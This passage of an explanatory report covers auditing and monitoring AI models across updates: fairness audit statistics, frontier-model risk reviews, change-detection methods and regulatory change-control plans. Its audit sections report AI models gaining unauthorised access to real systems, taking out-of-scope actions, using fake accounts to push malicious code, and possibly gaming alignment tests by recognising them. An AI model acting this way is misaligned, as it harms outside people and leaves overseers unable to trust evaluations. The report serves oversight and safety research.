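Once an update exists, an auditor can run the old and new models on the same fresh cases. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, used simulations to test how reliable such comparisons are. They followed models through ten periods of updates and compared each with the unchanged original. One set of audits tested whether updating had widened or narrowed the gap between two groups in the share of real cases that a model detects.

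Part of the difficulty is that random errors make small gaps look larger, because the size of a gap can't be negative. In one example, the old model detects 50 percent of cases in both groups, while the new one detects 50 percent in one group and 55 in the other, so the gap has grown by 5 points. With 2,000 cases from the first group and 500 from the second, an audit will on average measure the old model's gap as about 2 points and barely overstate the new model's, so it will find an average increase of only about 3 points. Averaging over ten periods cuts the random variation by two thirds but does not reduce this bias.

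Ceross and Zhu also compared two common ways of calculating a margin of error. Both repeatedly draw new samples from the audit's own data. The *percentile* method uses the spread of the results directly, and the *basic* method mirrors that spread around the original estimate, so the two intervals are equally wide. Both aim to include the true change 95 percent of the time. The table covers 2,000 simulated audits with 1,250 cases in each period, where a change of more than half a point counted as a reduction or an increase:

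| | Percentile | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that included the true change | 92.2% | 84.6% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| No conclusion | 1,919 | 1,581 |

About one in ten of the basic method's conclusions was wrong, including 13 that declared a reduction that hadn't happened, though an auditor under pressure to give a clear answer might prefer it. About one in 27 of the percentile method's conclusions was wrong, but it reached no conclusion in 96 percent of the audits, even with 12,500 cases in each. Ceross and Zhu selected the 20 update histories behind these audits, so the rates could differ elsewhere. They recommend reporting each group's results separately, because a gap can shrink when a model gets worse for the group it used to serve better.

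A customer of a hosted model has to make this comparison before the provider's notice period runs out.

### A verdict on July's models

Audits of the leading AI developers assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the company's models as of July 15. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what the developer intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low.

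Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

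The review appeared 97 days after the date it covered. By then, Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so the review's findings were almost one release cycle old when it was published.

How much of an audit applies to a later model depends on the reasons for its verdict. A verdict that a model is safe because it lacks some capability also covers weaker models, but not stronger ones. For example, METR (2026) describes part of the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 report as covering "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". A verdict based on good behavior can't be extended this way, because a less capable model could still behave worse.

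The limits of a model's capabilities are also becoming harder to establish. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on its capabilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends and results for earlier models. METR had much better access to company data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) again warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

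Anthropic's report also draws on experience with earlier models and on how the company trains them. That evidence could carry over if the training stays similar, though Anthropic warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The alignment assessment has to be repeated for each new model.

Safeguards around the models, such as monitoring and restricted access, can stay in place through many releases. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model decays fastest, assurance about the systems around it more slowly, and assurance about a company's governance slowest. They base this on reasoning rather than measurement, and there are exceptions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in a safety classifier that it had missed for eleven months. A safeguard that stops one model may also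 fail against a more capable one.

An audit's findings can go out of date even if the model stays the same. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in March. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a test in January.

### Running an audit on every checkpoint

A developer could use automated audits to repeat some of this work on every checkpoint. In an automated behavioural audit, a program puts the model in many invented situations, such as a task it can finish only by breaking a rule, and another model reads the transcripts and flags bad behaviour.

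However, an audit can easily miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. If each case appeared in one transcript, the rate was 1 in 47,000. At that rate, an audit that produced 1,000 comparable transcripts for a checkpoint would have a 2 percent chance of including such a case. Auditing all 144 checkpoints produced in a month at Cursor's pace would raise the chance to 95 percent, but only if the checkpoints all behaved alike, and the audits are meant to test whether they do.

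The search also left out a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and these contained the January incident. Anthropic noticed the omission while gathering files for METR. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This result is good evidence about break-ins over the internet, but the scan would have discarded any transcript in which a model misbehaved without going online.

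Some behaviour is common but appears only under certain conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people or organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Ten runs under the same conditions would have about a 90 percent chance of revealing behaviour this frequent at least once. An audit that never gave the model a similar opportunity might miss it however many runs it included.

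Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. In a series of checkpoints, fewer flagged transcripts could therefore mean better behaviour or better recognition of tests. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report. Such gaming becomes more likely if developers run the same audit on every checkpoint and use the results to choose the next one.

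An auditor can also examine a model's internal activity. *Alignment and Control* (2026), a newsletter, describes research by Fornasiere and colleagues on *oracles*, models trained to interpret the activity inside another model. Oracles work best on behaviour added by a specific round of extra training, because an earlier version without that behaviour exists for comparison. They work less well on behaviour that emerges during the main training or develops over many later stages. Developers can use one oracle on many variants of a model instead of training a new one for each, but every audit then has the same blind spot. Repeating the audit therefore adds little, as with AI code reviewers that miss the same faults.

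### Testing the remedies

Facchini recommends repeating an audit when the model changes instead of at fixed intervals. If a provider replaces its model every 110 days, a yearly audit describes an outdated model for 255 days, or 70 percent of the year. Repeating a narrow test can be quick. In October, one of Facchini's runs on Claude Fable 5.1 completed all 5,400 calls in 66 minutes. It takes people longer to interpret the results and decide whether the questions are the right ones.

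A retirement notice or a redirect can trigger a new audit, and some regulators already tie reassessment to changes. But Facchini found no announcement that would explain the change in GPT-4.1, so a customer waiting for one would have kept relying on the 2025 results. Customers also need to run their own regular checks, using statistical methods that can detect unannounced changes.

Auditing a class of models instead of a single one would produce evidence that stays valid longer but predicts any one model's behaviour less precisely. Across Facchini's 36 combinations of model and pitch, the average premium for elite founders was d = 0.49, and the true premiums had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.21. If another model and pitch followed the same pattern, their premium would usually fall between about 0.07 and 0.91. This range is rough because the 36 results came from only six models.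 A regulator could use it to predict that the next model will favour elite founders, but not whether the premium will be negligible or very large.

The class can be an even less reliable guide to dangerous behaviour. XenoSpectrum reports that both Anthropic and the institute found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, so judging it by the others would have understated the danger.

Outside evaluators could also examine the training pipeline that produces the models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised them continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can help assess pipelines as well as finished models. Evidence about a pipeline could cover several releases if the company reports changes to the pipeline. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the evaluator METR has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic,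 and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw.

Facchini also proposes that every response identify the exact version that produced it. That would have revealed Google's redirect at once, but it wouldn't catch every change. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from d = 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks while the model name in its responses stayed the same. The rise held under the stricter analysis, although with only one repeat it could be ordinary variation between runs. Customers also need to keep their exact prompts, settings and scoring rules. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts sent to GPT-4.1 only because the 2025 file still existed and matched the new one byte for byte.

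## How can an outsider tell that a model in use has changed?

Facchini repeated a large test after a year and learned that GPT-4.1 behaved differently. The payment company can't wait that long, because its service acts on a hosted model's answers every day. It needs a smaller test that it can repeat often, and a rule for deciding when a difference is more than chance.

### Three reasons a score can fall

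Suppose the company checks a random sample of each week's complaints, and the share that the model sorts correctly falls from 90 to 86 percent. The complaints may have become harder to sort (*data drift*), perhaps because a new kind of fraud has appeared. The provider may have changed the model. Or the measurement may have changed, for instance if someone updated a second language model that grades the answers.

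The company can separate these causes by sending a fixed set of old complaints every week, in exactly the same words, and by keeping a frozen model for comparison. It could be an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, running on the company's own machines. It needn't be good at the task as long as it stays the same.

| What changed | Hosted model, fixed complaints | Frozen model, fixed complaints | Frozen model, new complaints |
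|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Same score | Same score | Different score |
| The hosted model | Different score | Same score | Same score |
| The measurement | Different score | Different score | Different score |

Test results count as the same if they differ only by chance, and the company can measure how much they vary by chance by running each test several times on one day. Ceross and Zhu compare updated models with a frozen original because the original's answers to a given case never change, although its error rate can change when the population does. The company should also save old answers and regrade them from time to time, since a change in their scores means that the grading has changed.

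### The prime-number test

A fixed set of prompts can still mislead if it is badly chosen. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on the same questions. The most publicized result came from the paper's first version, which asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent between March and June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

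All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) reran it with 500 composite numbers and concluded in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that neither version of GPT-4 could tell primes from composites. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Further training can easily change behaviour while leaving capability intact.

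Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 percent to 51.1 percent, about what a model would score by calling every number composite. The critics had left out composites with a factor below 30, but about four fifths of the composites in the revised test's range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could handle many of these easy cases, which probably explains why it did much better on the revised test than the critics' result would suggest.

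The revised paper also shows a change in behaviour that doesn't depend on the choice of numbers. In March, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 percent. In June the same request made almost no difference, because the model no longer followed it and its answers averaged four characters instead of 638. This would have been a problem for a customer whose software relied on that prompt, even if another prompt could have restored the old performance.

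The payment company's fixed set could have the same flaw as the first prime test. If it contained only fraud complaints, a model that began to label every complaint as fraud would appear to improve.

### False alarms from daily tests

Once the company has a good set of prompts, it might test the model every day and raise an alarm whenever the result is so bad that an unchanged model would do that poorly only 5 percent of the time. If the model doesn't change and the daily results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79 percent. A stricter limit would reduce false alarms but miss small, lasting declines, because the company would still be judging each day by itself.

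*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects this problem to an older branch of statistics that tries to detect a change quickly while limiting false alarms. One classic method, which E. S. Page published in 1954, is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero, and updates it after each test:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is how many standard deviations worse than usual the day's result is. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up in S, and is commonly set to half the smallest lasting change the team wants to catch. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a run of good days from hiding a later decline. The alarm sounds when S reaches a limit h.

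For example, the company sends the model 400 fixed complaints a day. The model usually makes 40 errors, with a standard deviation of 5 from day to day. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a bad week might look like this:

| Day | Errors | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 42 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 48 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 46 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 44 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 48 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 48 | 1.6 | 4.7 |

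The chart raises an alarm on day 7. The daily 5 percent rule would have required at least 49 errors in one day, so it would not have raised an alarm that week.

A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. If the daily results are independent and follow a normal distribution, the averages are:

| Alarm rule | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a lasting rise of 5 errors |
|---|---|---|
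| Single day, 5 percent level | 20 | 4 |
| CUSUM, h = 3 | 118 | 6 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 336 | 8 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 930 | 10 |
| Single day, stricter limit | 930 | 52 |

With one false alarm every 930 days, CUSUM detects the decline about five times as fast as a rule applied to each day separately. The daily 5 percent rule is faster still, but it raises a false alarm every three weeks, and engineers may soon stop investigating its alarms.

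### Tests by betting

CUSUM will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. A test by betting can limit the chance that this ever happens. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the model has got worse. The company draws labelled complaints at random, one at a time. The gambler's money doubles each time the model gets a complaint wrong and shrinks to eight ninths each time the model gets one right.

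If the model still makes its usual 10 percent of errors, each bet multiplies the stake by 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1 on average, so the game is fair. A gambler in a fair game can't average more than the original dollar. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a gambler who stopped there would average more than $1. This means the company can raise an alarm at $20 with at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, no matter how long it keeps betting or how often it checks. In general, if nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever grows to 1/α times its starting value is at most α.

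If the error rate has doubled to 20 percent, the gambler reaches $20 after a little over 70 complaints on average. Waiting for $100 cuts the chance of a false alarm to 1 percent but takes about 110 complaints.

The method is slow to detect late changes because the gambler keeps losing money while the model is fine. After 1,000 complaints with no change, the stake is typically worth less than a trillionth of a dollar. If the error rate then doubles, the gambler needs roughly 900 more complaints to reach $20. The company can bring in a new gambler at regular intervals, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. CUSUM avoids the long recovery because its total can't fall below zero, which is like resetting the gambler's stake to one dollar whenever it drops below that.

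### Is it still the same model?

Accuracy tests need labelled complaints, and they miss changes that don't affect the score. If the company only wants to know whether the model has changed, it can compare answers without deciding which are right.

Outsiders can't tell from the providers' documents whether a model in use has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered versioned model names, but none published enough for an outsider to match a response to the safety evaluation of the exact model that produced it. Six had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or banned competitive uses in ways that could discourage outside testing.

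*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for whether two sets of answers come from the same model. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, or compares the service's new answers with its earlier ones. The test counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the two models probably differ. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent across trials for changes such as coarser rounding of the weights. In 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that the answers from 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

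The test is less effective at detecting subtle changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test usually missed 8-bit rounding in a smaller model, and that different serving software could make the same model look like two different models.

A customer can check more cheaply by using the model's token probabilities. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could choose, and some providers return the highest of these. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and compares the average log probabilities from two periods. Log probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because providers process requests in batches. To allow for this, the test shuffles the results from both periods and counts how often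 a random split produces a difference at least as large.

A test of the log-probability method used 290 altered copies of five small models. Given one altered and one unaltered copy, the method ranked the altered one as more changed 92 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Model equality testing scored 67 percent, partly because many of the alterations were tiny. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check for a year would cost 14 cents with log probabilities and $146 with model equality testing.

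*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only text, because only 23 percent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities. The test searches for *border inputs*, prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. On these prompts the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, even at the setting where it should always choose the likelier one. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same token. On a similar set of altered models, this test scored 90 percent at a yearly cost of $2.20, while the best rival that used only text scored 88 percent at $67.

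The newest method can also suggest which model has replaced the old one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a model to choose from a list of numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, so 50 answers to each of five such questions form a fingerprint. The method was almost always right about whether a reseller was serving the advertised model, including when the substitute came from the same family. For the four models whose costs were calculated, a check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-time cost of up to 96 cents for the reference fingerprint. In simulations, ten answers to each question were enough to identify the right substitute from 15 candidates 99.9 percent of the time.

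### What the live monitors found

In 2025, hourly tracking of log probabilities on 189 services found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Almost all involved open-weight models. None were at OpenAI, where the researchers tracked 19 services for a combined 6.9 years. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. The test with border inputs found eight lasting changes on 53 services in 23 days. One matched a public changelog entry, which showed that Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

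*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines fingerprints with the betting idea. Every few hours, it sends 800 short requests, compares the answers with a baseline, and adds the result to the evidence so far. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, new serving software and coarser rounding at the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a small change in the randomness setting, from 0.7 to 0.6.

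When the monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, the company confirmed it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but a customer might not have cared about the switch. Sensitive tests pick up many such changes. Miao and colleagues altered only the settings around four unchanged models, for instance by asking for answers in a particular format. These changes set off the alarm in at least 99 percent of checks on one DeepSeek model.

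A fingerprint is therefore most useful for deciding when to retest the model. At the prices Miao and colleagues calculated, the payment company could run one every day for less than $20 a year, and rerun its labelled complaints only when the fingerprint changes.

### Finding out what changed

After an alarm, the company can read the cases on which the old and new answers differ, as it would when testing a new version. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures the share of fixed requests whose outcome differs. For the payment company, the outcome would be the complaint's category. The company should also measure this share between two runs of the same version, to see how many differences are due to chance. The measure misses changes within a category. For example, if the model also writes replies to customers, they could become rude while every complaint stayed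 in its category.

*Model diffing* compares two models, including their internals, to find differences. One tool for this is a crosscoder, an extra network that learns a shared list of features for describing both models' internal activity. A feature that is active in only one model may explain why the two behave differently. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies crosscoders to models with different designs, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It trains each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of internal states, and a language model then describes each feature. The descriptions may be wrong, so the researchers strengthen or weaken the relevant features and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

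A simpler method subtracts one model's internal activity from the other's and translates the difference into words. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares its own crosscoder with one such method, the Activation Difference Lens from 2025. The simpler method relies on an AI agent that questions the model repeatedly, while the crosscoder produces a fixed set of findings to read. A language model graded the findings from 1 to 5, with a 2 for identifying the subject or style of the extra training. For the simpler method, the comparison used the best published result on each task, which was obtained under a different procedure, so small differences in the grades are weak evidence of which method is better.

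Crosscoders need access to both models' internal activity, which a customer of a hosted model doesn't have. The provider could use crosscoders to examine an update before release, but the payment company has to look for changes in the model's answers.

### A fault that the evaluations missed

Even a provider with full access can overlook a change in its own service. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem at first looked like normal variation but came from three separate faults, not from a deliberate change to the models. One fault sent some requests to wrongly configured servers and, at its worst, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another came from a shortcut for finding the most likely next tokens,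 which sometimes gave wrong results on one type of chip. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains why detection took so long. The company relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and staged releases, but its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company was still adding to the list of affected models on September 12, five days before it declared the incident resolved.

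Averages can hide such a fault. If it affected 16 percent of requests and made the model fail an extra 10 percent of those tasks, the overall score would fall by only 1.6 points, which is probably too small a drop to detect with a benchmark of 500 tasks. An outside monitor might also have missed the fault because Anthropic's system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server, so some users met the fault repeatedly while others rarely saw it.

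Users complained again in spring 2026, but the causes were different. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the company's products, including its coding agent. One was an instruction to keep answers short. It had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3 percent drop. Another change was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once after an hour's pause, but kept clearing it at every turn. At first, neither staff use nor internal evaluations reproduced the problems. Anthropic credits users who sent in specific examples.

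The underlying model service was unaffected, so a fingerprint of that service would have shown no change. Customers have to monitor the product they use, and both incidents suggest they should track user complaints as well as test scores.

### Rare behaviour, recognised tests and late alarms

Like audits, monitoring easily misses rare behaviour. If a new version mishandles 1 complaint in 10,000, a daily test with 400 complaints will include such a case about once every 25 days. A fingerprint might show that the weights changed, but not that they now cause this fault. It may miss the change entirely if the provider alters only a filter for dangerous requests, since the answer to "x" would stay the same.

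A provider or reseller could also recognise the test. Miao and colleagues note that a dishonest reseller could send their probes to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. Model equality testing is harder to evade this way because customers can use prompts from their own work, though it costs more than a one-letter prompt.

Finally, every alarm comes some time after the change. In the CUSUM example, the model's error rate rose from 10 percent to 11.25. If the payment company handles 2,000 disputes a day, that means 25 more mistakes each day, or about 210 before a chart with h = 4 raises the alarm. Testing 1,600 complaints a day instead of 400 would cut the delay to a little over three days and the number of extra mistakes to about 80. After the alarm, the company can return to an older dated version of a hosted model only if the provider still offers one, and it also has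 to find the customers whose disputes the model misjudged.

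## Can a certificate cover changes that have not been made yet?

After an alarm, the payment company knows that its model has changed, but not whether a certificate issued for the old model is still valid. A certificate is a formal statement that an artifact meets a standard, and it normally applies to the version examined. A regulator that insisted on examining every update could never keep up with a developer that releases one every five hours. If the regulator ignored updates, the certificate would soon describe a product that nobody uses, just as audit findings expire when a provider replaces the model.

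Regulators and standards bodies have tried approving a range of changes in advance, defining which changes void the certificate, and replacing a certificate issued on a single date with evidence collected continuously.

### Approving a list of changes

Medical device makers in the United States generally have to file another application to change a device already on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In 2022 Congress authorised an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker submits the plan along with the device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them together. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the changes listed in the plan without applying again.

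The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. It also gives the expected frequency of updates and states whether software will install them automatically.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, and inform users.
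- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol deals with the risks.

A maker could plan to retrain its model on more scans of the same kind, accept images from another brand of scanner, or add the patient's age as an input. It would still need a new application to give the device a new purpose, and generally to change the plan itself. It would probably also need one to release a planned update that failed its test. A maker that departs from the plan risks having its devices seized. Makers don't need a plan for minor changes that never required an application.

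The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but it recommends that plans cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan doesn't give a maker blanket permission to replace the model or let it learn by itself.

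US law also guards against bio-creep, the decline that can build up through small permitted losses. Many devices reach the market because their makers show they are as safe and effective as an existing device. If the existing device has a plan, the new device must match the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. Makers can use an updated version as the benchmark only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

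### One update to a lung-scan program

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a plan for later updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under that plan. The first version used only the scan. The second adds a model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and uses the first version when this information is missing.

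The researchers, some of whom work for the program's maker, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version correctly identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one, and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the new one was right about eight of them. Twenty-nine patients lacked a lung-capacity measurement, so the two versions had to give the same answer for each of them.

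The plan required the new version to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one in both sensitivity and specificity, and the new version met this requirement. This non-inferiority margin is generous for a program that finds fewer than half of cases. A true loss of just under 10 points in sensitivity would mean missing about eight more of the 83 patients. The plan also required at least 30 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. Because the comparison is with the authorised version, successive updates couldn't each lose another 10 points.

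The maker avoided a new clinical study by reusing patients from the original study, even though it already knew that study's results. That is reasonable for a single planned update, but the test would become less reliable if the maker used it to choose among many possible updates. An update can also match the old version and still share its weaknesses. Among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, both versions found only 11.8 percent of cases.

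### Why so few makers have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, examined how often device makers use these plans. They identified 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43, or 5.4 percent, had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

They also checked whether public documents for each plan included a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and an explanation of how the maker would notify users. For 72 percent of the plans, the documents included all four. The other 28 percent, about 12 plans, may well contain the missing elements, since the study measured public reporting. But a hospital that relies on those documents can't tell exactly what the FDA approved.

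Dabek and colleagues found that makers with varying levels of experience had obtained plans, so the process doesn't seem to be open only to experts. They attribute the low numbers to barriers that nobody has yet identified. Timing probably explains part of it, because the FDA didn't issue its final guidance until December 2024, near the end of the second of the three years. Some makers may also have had no significant changes in mind, and for them a plan would be wasted effort.

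Other makers may be waiting to see whether a plan saves time. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that it is hard to tell whether the plans deliver the efficiencies makers want. A maker has to pay for the extra work now but saves time only if it later makes the changes it predicted.

Changes are especially hard to predict for new kinds of AI. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of innovative devices often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. It adds that, in US manufacturers' experience, a plan allows only as much flexibility as the regulator will accept. A plan for annual retraining on new scans is much easier to write than a plan for replacing the underlying model with one that doesn't exist yet.

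### Changes that void the certificate

The European Union's AI Act defines which changes to a system require a new assessment. It applies its strictest rules to *high-risk* systems, including many used in hiring, education and medicine. Before selling one, the provider has to complete a *conformity assessment*, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Act treats a system that has undergone a *substantial modification* as a new system, which needs a new assessment.

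According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

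CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies the definition to a hypothetical retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds in performance reviews and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. If so, the retailer also takes on the legal duties of a provider. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the tool on the latest year of applications or lower the score needed for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the language model inside it with a newer one. Any of these could alter who gets an interview, and whether the change is substantial depends heavily on which changes the first assessment covered.

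Under the EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE cites, a maker reassessing a modified product doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the modification left unaffected. Somebody still has to show which aspects those are, as in incremental verification.

The Act also has an exemption that resembles the American plans. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. Freyer and colleagues treat this as a form of change control plan, while Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, argue that the EU has no equivalent pathway. Both descriptions are defensible, because the Act exempts planned changes but doesn't set out a detailed procedure like the FDA's for approving a plan. In December 2025 the Commission proposed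 adding change control plans to the EU's rules for medical devices.

A bigger difference is who checks the list. The FDA reviews an American maker's plan. For most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A company that sells a hiring tool can therefore write and approve its own list of permitted changes. It has a reason to make the list broad, because a broad list would spare it later assessments.

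### A permitted change that upsets another system

Even a list written in good faith can miss effects outside the system. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. A second system, on the ward, uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm about the patient after surgery. The first system's provider then recalibrates its model on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and the model becomes more accurate for elderly people.

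The ward system's makers tested it with the old risk scores. If the new model gives some patients lower scores, the ward system will wait longer before alerting a nurse about them. The update is probably not a substantial modification of the scoring system, and the ward system hasn't changed, so the rules may not require anyone to reassess the pair. The concert refund example had the same problem, but here different companies own the two parts, and perhaps neither can test them together.

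Article 72 of the Act will also require providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. They must collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, which may reveal problems that the initial assessment missed. Many medical systems rely on another company's general-purpose model, which that company may retrain. In *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, Khan and Saeed (2026) therefore describe how monitoring duties are divided among the model developer, the system's provider and the hospital as a substantive governance question. In the ward example, the hospital may be the only party that can see both the new risk scores and the late alarms.

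### Postponed rules and a reason not to update

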